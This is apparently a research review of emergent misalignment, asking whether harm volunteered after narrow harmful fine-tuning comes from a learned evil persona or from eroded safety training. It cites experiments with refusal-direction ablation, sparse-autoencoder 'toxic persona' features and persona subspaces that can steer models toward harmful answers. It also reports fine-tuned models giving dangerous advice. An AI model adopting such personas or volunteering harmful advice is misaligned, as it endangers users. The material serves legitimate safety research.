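The judge's instructions for scoring coherence, reproduced in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), assign 0 to text that makes no sense and 50 to a somewhat confused, rambling answer. A score of 100 requires clear understanding and no hallucinations. But the instructions also require the judge to ignore whether an answer is correct, so a completely wrong one can still score 100.

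A fluent but dangerous mistake can therefore pass the coherence test and receive a low alignment score. Wang and colleagues found a likely example after fine-tuning GPT-4o on ordinary Python functions. When a user asked how to put out a pan of burning oil, the model correctly warned against water but suggested baking powder or flour, which can feed the fire. The grader labelled 8% of its answers to this question misaligned, but the model may just have become worse at giving advice.

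Overall, 2% of its answers were misaligned and 8% were incoherent. Across the datasets of human-written text that Wang and colleagues tried, misalignment and incoherence rose together. Among versions of safety-trained GPT-4o that gave few incoherent answers, misalignment was below 1% for every such dataset. They suspect that training made the models produce garbled, provocative text, some of which was just coherent enough to count as misaligned.

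The rate of harmful answers a study reports also depends on how it treats incoherent ones. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are incoherent and 12 of the remaining 60 are harmful. The rate is 12% if the study divides by all answers and 20% if it divides by the coherent ones, as EMERGE does. Wang and colleagues instead generate a new answer whenever one is incoherent. The three methods would give nearly the same rate for an ablated model with few incoherent answers, but not for a badly damaged fine-tuned model.

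Testing a model's abilities separately helps identify this kind of damage. In EMERGE, Ministral 3 14B had the largest average shift toward misalignment, 0.565, but also lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. Domingues and colleagues warn that part of its shift may reflect this loss. Gemma 3 4B lost almost as much ability but shifted by only 0.217, so lost ability can't fully explain the differences between models.

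Differences in answer length can also distort results. Rao and colleagues first found that 40 examples of safe financial advice were enough to realign a misaligned model, which then resisted being misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. Ablated and fine-tuned models may also give answers of different lengths, because only the fine-tuned model has learned to imitate a new dataset.

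### What a test of an ablated model would require

The natural starting point is an open model on which harmful training has a large effect. Drake and Eberstadt found that training all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice produced about 19% misaligned answers, far more than training on insecure code did. An ablated version of the same model could be asked the same questions, with medical answers reported separately.

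A small rate of misaligned answers would be hard to interpret without the random-direction control described earlier. When Drake and Eberstadt added random directions to a model's activations, about 1.1% of its answers were misaligned. That figure is only a rough guide for an ablated model, because ablation removes a direction instead of adding one.

If an ablated model gave no harmful answers to eight questions sampled 50 times each, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, by the usual 95% upper limit of 3 divided by the number of answers (400). That limit is far below 19%, but it is above the 0.3% that Drake and Eberstadt found after training all the weights on insecure code, so the result would not clearly distinguish the ablated model from theirs. The real uncertainty is larger because answers to the same question tend to be similar. Adding new questions would reduce it more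 than sampling more answers to the same eight.

The format of the prompts could also hide the effect of training. Evans reports that models gave more misaligned answers when a question was formatted like the coding data. *Conditional misalignment* describes models that appear aligned on the standard questions but not in contexts that resemble their training. A fine-tuned model could therefore match an ablated one on plain questions but differ sharply from it when the same questions are formatted as coding tasks.

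## Whether volunteered harm is a learned character or worn-down safety training

Researchers have proposed two main explanations of why narrow harmful training can make a model volunteer harm on ordinary questions. The character explanation is that the harmful training strengthens a harmful persona (a consistent way of answering) that the model could already imitate because its earlier training text described many villains and swindlers. The erosion explanation is that the harmful training wears down what the model learned in safety training, so the model drifts back towards how it behaved before that training.

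Ablation reproduces only one kind of erosion, the loss of refusals.

### Features that strengthen after bad advice

Wang and colleagues looked for a persona inside versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code or bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of its 2.1 million features, each with its own direction in the activations. They ran GPT-4o on 44 questions before and after the harmful training and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then tested which of these affected behaviour by adding the features' directions to the original model's activations and subtracting them from those of the misaligned models.

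One feature, which the researchers call the toxic persona, controlled misalignment more strongly than any other. In web text it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chat logs it responds to jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a role. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misaligned answers in the fine-tuned models. Several other strong features respond to sarcasm, including mock advice to do something reckless.

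When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, although the model still gave no misaligned answers. Those appeared once the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The jailbroken control's training data contained 2% harmful examples, so its features may have changed even though its answers were clean.

These results fit the character explanation well, but they don't rule out erosion of safety training. Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the pretrained version of GPT-4o, so the toxic persona probably existed before chat training. Chat training may have suppressed the persona, in which case eroding that training would also make it more active.

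A follow-up from December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that had weakened most. One is especially active at the start of each assistant reply. Restoring it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% across the misaligned models. But many protective features like this one caused only limited misalignment when suppressed in the original model.

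This asymmetry counts against pure erosion. If erosion were the whole explanation, weakening the helpful assistant should be enough to produce a harmful one. The evidence is limited because the experiment suppressed one feature at a time, and fine-tuning may weaken many together.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four models with public weights. Harmful training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas, and weakened those for safety and for being an assistant. Adding a single feature to an aligned model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

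Because these models are open, researchers could also measure the same features after ablation. If ablation made the harmful features more active, losing refusals would already be moving the model towards the persona. If their activity didn't change, losing refusals and adopting the persona would look like separate changes.

### One persona or several

If different harmful datasets strengthen the same persona, the resulting models should change in the same direction. Researchers can compute a misalignment direction much as they compute the refusal direction, by subtracting a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. In early work on Qwen2.5-14B, these directions carried over between models. Removing the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model trained on reckless sports advice.

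Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this agreement depends on the format of the training data. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Before any direction was removed, the OLMo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

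The researchers also changed the format of several datasets while keeping the content, for example by turning medical advice into short programs that return the same advice. This roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers on average. If any harmful training data switched on a single evil persona, the rate should not depend so much on whether the data looks like conversation or code.

Li and colleagues go further and argue that the effect is "fundamentally different from persona changes". Their fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training data, as measured by the original model's activations. Across four models trained on insecure code, the rank correlation between this distance and harm averaged −0.75. When they instead told the original models to act evil, it averaged −0.08.

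However, the second average combines very different values. With the evil prompt, the correlation was −0.66 in OLMo, nearly the same as after fine-tuning (−0.65), but +0.69 in Gemma, so the two models' values cancel out. The comparison therefore doesn't show that prompted personas lack such a pattern. A persona learned from examples could also well be strongest in situations like those examples. The results are better evidence against one universal evil persona than against personas in general.

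The models' self-descriptions don't fit a single villainous character either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets. Some of the resulting models that gave harmful answers described themselves as misaligned, while others identified as aligned AI systems. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* raises the possibility that training both pushes the assistant towards harmful personas and damages the model's ability to keep different personas apart. The paper proposes preserving that ability during harmful training to see whether the assistant still shifts towards harmful personas.

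### Blocking the persona during training

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to find the persona before any harmful training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described a careful speaker. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflects how the instruction described the speaker.

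Nadaf did this for four subjects, including medicine and code, and for each kept the subspace spanned by the four directions that captured most of the difference. The model's activations have 5,120 dimensions, so two random subspaces of this size would share about 4/5,120, or 0.08%. The subjects' subspaces shared 51% on average, so the model represents a reckless speaker in much the same way across subjects.

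Removing the subspace from the activations throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of equal size left them at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the untouched model also produced misaligned answers, up to 45.4% at the highest strength that kept the text coherent.

The second result supports the character explanation more strongly because it involves no harmful training. The first is weaker because blocking the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice. Its score for giving such advice on the training subject fell from 0.902 to 0.000, so it had no bad advice to generalize to other subjects. A more convincing experiment would block the persona in a model that still gave bad advice when asked about medicine.

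Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of its misaligned answers. The rest may have another cause, or removal may work less well at that stage. Nadaf also extracted the subspace from a finished chat model, so even if the contrast between reckless and careful speakers comes from pretraining, safety training might have sharpened it.

### Whether similar probabilities show a return to the pretrained model

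Fine-tuning can erode safety training because networks often lose earlier skills when they learn new ones. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) lists such forgetting as a partial explanation of emergent misalignment. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, makes the stronger claim that training on insecure code lets the pretrained model's old behaviour return.

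Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the chat model made from it, and a misaligned model made by training the chat model on insecure code. Giordani gave all three a prewritten answer in which an AI wishes for something violent, and recorded the probabilities they assigned to the answer's words. The chat model assigned very low probabilities. The pretrained and misaligned models assigned much higher probabilities that were very similar to each other.

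A return to the pretrained state would look like that, but harmless answers provide a check. Giordani's appendix gives the average log probability of 400 answers from each of several datasets. Numbers closer to zero mean more probable answers, and they can be compared only within a row because answers differ in length.

| Answers | Pretrained | Chat model | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
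| Harmful answers to harmful requests | −171.2 | −235.3 | −164.7 |
| Answers to general instructions | −95.3 | −123.9 | −81.9 |
| True answers to TruthfulQA questions | −43.1 | −77.5 | −33.9 |

In every row, the chat model gave the answers a low probability, and training on insecure code raised it to slightly above the pretrained level. Relative to the chat model's value, the rise was 30% for harmful answers, 34% for general instructions and 56% for true answers. Giordani acknowledges that harmful and harmless datasets show no significant difference.

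The similar probabilities therefore don't show a return to harmful behaviour. More likely, chat training makes a model assign low probability to almost any wording outside its own style of answer, even a plain true statement, and fine-tuning weakens this effect. By another measure, the effect weakened only partly. The model's uncertainty about the next word, averaged over the harmful answers, rose from 1.14 to 1.25, about a third of the way to the pretrained model's 1.48.

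A better test would compare two answers to the same question. Let h be the log-probability of a harmful answer and g that of a harmless one, and take the margin

D = h − g

If fine-tuning makes all unfamiliar text more probable by the same amount c, the margin stays at (h + c) − (g + c) = D. The model has reverted in the relevant sense only if D rises towards its value in the pretrained model. The harmless answer should be a helpful reply to an ordinary question. If it were a refusal, D would rise in an ablated model merely because refusals had become less probable. The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues has a mode that compares pairs of answers in this way, though they didn't use it in their own experiments.

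Nadaf's results show that h can be misleading on its own. Training on bad data from four subjects raised the average log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2, and training on harmless data from four subjects raised it by 115.2. But when the models wrote their own answers, 26.9% were misaligned for the model trained on bad data, compared with 1.0% for the model trained on harmless data.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared answers instead of probabilities. They asked pretrained and misaligned Qwen models the same questions and scored how harmless the answers were. On 320 questions about harm, the scores of all seven misaligned models differed significantly from the pretrained model's. Across questions, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of about 0.3, so the pretrained model's score accounts for roughly 9% (0.3 squared)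 of the variation in the misaligned model's.

This is weak support for reversion, and some of the correlation may exist only because certain questions tend to get harmful answers from any model. The training data also mattered, since models trained on different harmful datasets did badly on different questions. If the models had only reverted to their pretrained behavior, they would have been much more alike.

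### Misaligned answers after harmless but odd data

Safety training can wear down without harmful training data. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two odd but harmless datasets. One contained 5,000 exchanges about unpopular tastes in art, music and similar subjects. The other had 200 correct answers that involved excrement, such as facts about manure. The team then asked each model the original eight questions, repeating each question 150 times.

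| Training data | Coherent answers out of 1,200 | Misaligned answers | Share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular tastes | 918 | 54 | 5.88% |
| Excrement | 1,039 | 47 | 4.52% |

Another team had reported 4.01% after training on insecure code. If the two experiments were comparable, the code's harmful content would have added nothing to the effect of training on any strange dataset, and there would be little need to explain the result by a harmful persona.

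The choice of judge makes such close comparisons unreliable. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers from the unpopular-tastes model with different judges and cut-offs, the rate ranged from 3.72% to 12.87%. Nearly a quarter of that model's answers were also too incoherent to count, so damage to the model may explain some of the misaligned ones. But these problems can't account for all results from harmful data. With the judge setting that gave 5.88% and 4.52%, another team's model, harmfully trained on legal questions, scored 32.71%.

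Harmless data also doesn't always produce such rates. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), 7.5% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 0.2% after training on secure code. Unlike a long list of unpopular tastes, secure code is ordinary material for a chat model. Odd data may cause the misalignment by pushing the model far from its usual answers.

Training on unpopular tastes may also suggest a persona. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on such tastes and found that its misalignment direction had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the one from training on bad medical advice. A model that learns to like what most people dislike may be learning to be contrary, and that could extend to the advice it gives. The dataset isn't neutral between the two explanations just because it is harmless. Gupta and colleagues say they can't tell from their rates whether the cause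 is eroded safety training, a persona or lost ability.

### What a clean ablated result would rule out

If tests show that an ablated model no longer refuses harmful requests but volunteers no harm on ordinary questions, then losing refusals is not enough to cause volunteered harm in that model. This would rule out the simplest form of the erosion explanation, that a misaligned model is merely one that no longer refuses.

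Even if an ablated model volunteered no harm, wider erosion of safety training could still explain why a fine-tuned model does. Besides refusal, safety training may teach a model to warn about dangers, question reckless plans and be gentle with someone in distress. Ablation is meant to leave these behaviors intact, whereas fine-tuning could erode them along with the refusals. Lost refusals might also contribute to volunteered harm only in combination with other changes, in which case an ablated model without those changes would still volunteer none.

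Both explanations therefore predict much the same result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ablated model has a 90% chance of not volunteering harm if the character explanation is right, and an 80% chance if the erosion explanation is right. Someone who began by giving each explanation a 50% chance, and then saw no volunteered harm, should raise the character explanation to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. If the model did volunteer harm, they should make a larger change and lower it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or 33%. That result would favour erosion, provided that removing a random direction did not have the same effect.

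Wang and colleagues' helpful-only GPT-4o, which never had safety training, gives a better idea of what wider erosion might do. When the researchers trained it on harmless human-written answers, its misalignment score rose from 7% to as much as three times that, but most of its harmful answers were still of the few types it had given before. Training it on bad advice made it give harmful answers to a much wider range of questions, in nearly the same pattern as the safety-trained GPT-4o.

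A model with no safety training still changed a great deal when it was trained on bad advice, so erosion of safety training can't be the whole explanation in that case. Training on the harmless data seems to have amplified faults that were already present. Both processes may be real and produce different patterns of harm, which a single misalignment rate would not distinguish.

The following comparison models would separate the explanations better than an ablated model can alone:

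| Comparison model | Prediction if a persona causes the harm | Prediction if erosion causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The pretrained model, with neutral examples that show it how to answer questions | Harm on different questions from the misaligned model | Harm on largely the same questions |
| A chat model from the same pretrained model, trained without safety data | Little volunteered harm | Volunteered harm similar to the misaligned model's |
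| The original, trained on harmless data until it gives as few warnings as the misaligned model | Little volunteered harm | About as much volunteered harm |
| The original, trained on the same harmful answers to requests that give a legitimate reason for them | Little volunteered harm | About as much volunteered harm |

The third model matters most for covering what ablation misses, because it would lose safety behaviour other than refusals without being trained on anything harmful. Its training data should be ordinary, so that they don't suggest a contrary persona. Experimenters could then ablate the refusal direction in both this model and the misaligned one, so that the two comply at similar rates.

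Results for all these models need to be reported separately for each question. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the average alignment score was 32.1 points lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code when the question asked for the model's wish, but only 2.6 points lower when the user was bored. Ablation makes models more likely to claim inner states, so an ablated model might also answer the wish question differently without having become more harmful. The boredom question is less likely to be affected by this problem.

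The fourth comparison has already given conflicting results. In the original experiment on GPT-4o, giving a legitimate reason for the insecure code practically eliminated volunteered harm, which favours the character explanation. When Nadaf repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-14B, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned without the reason and 4.5% to 8.0% with it. Rates this low make a difference hard to detect, so the comparison needs a model in which training on insecure code has a large effect.
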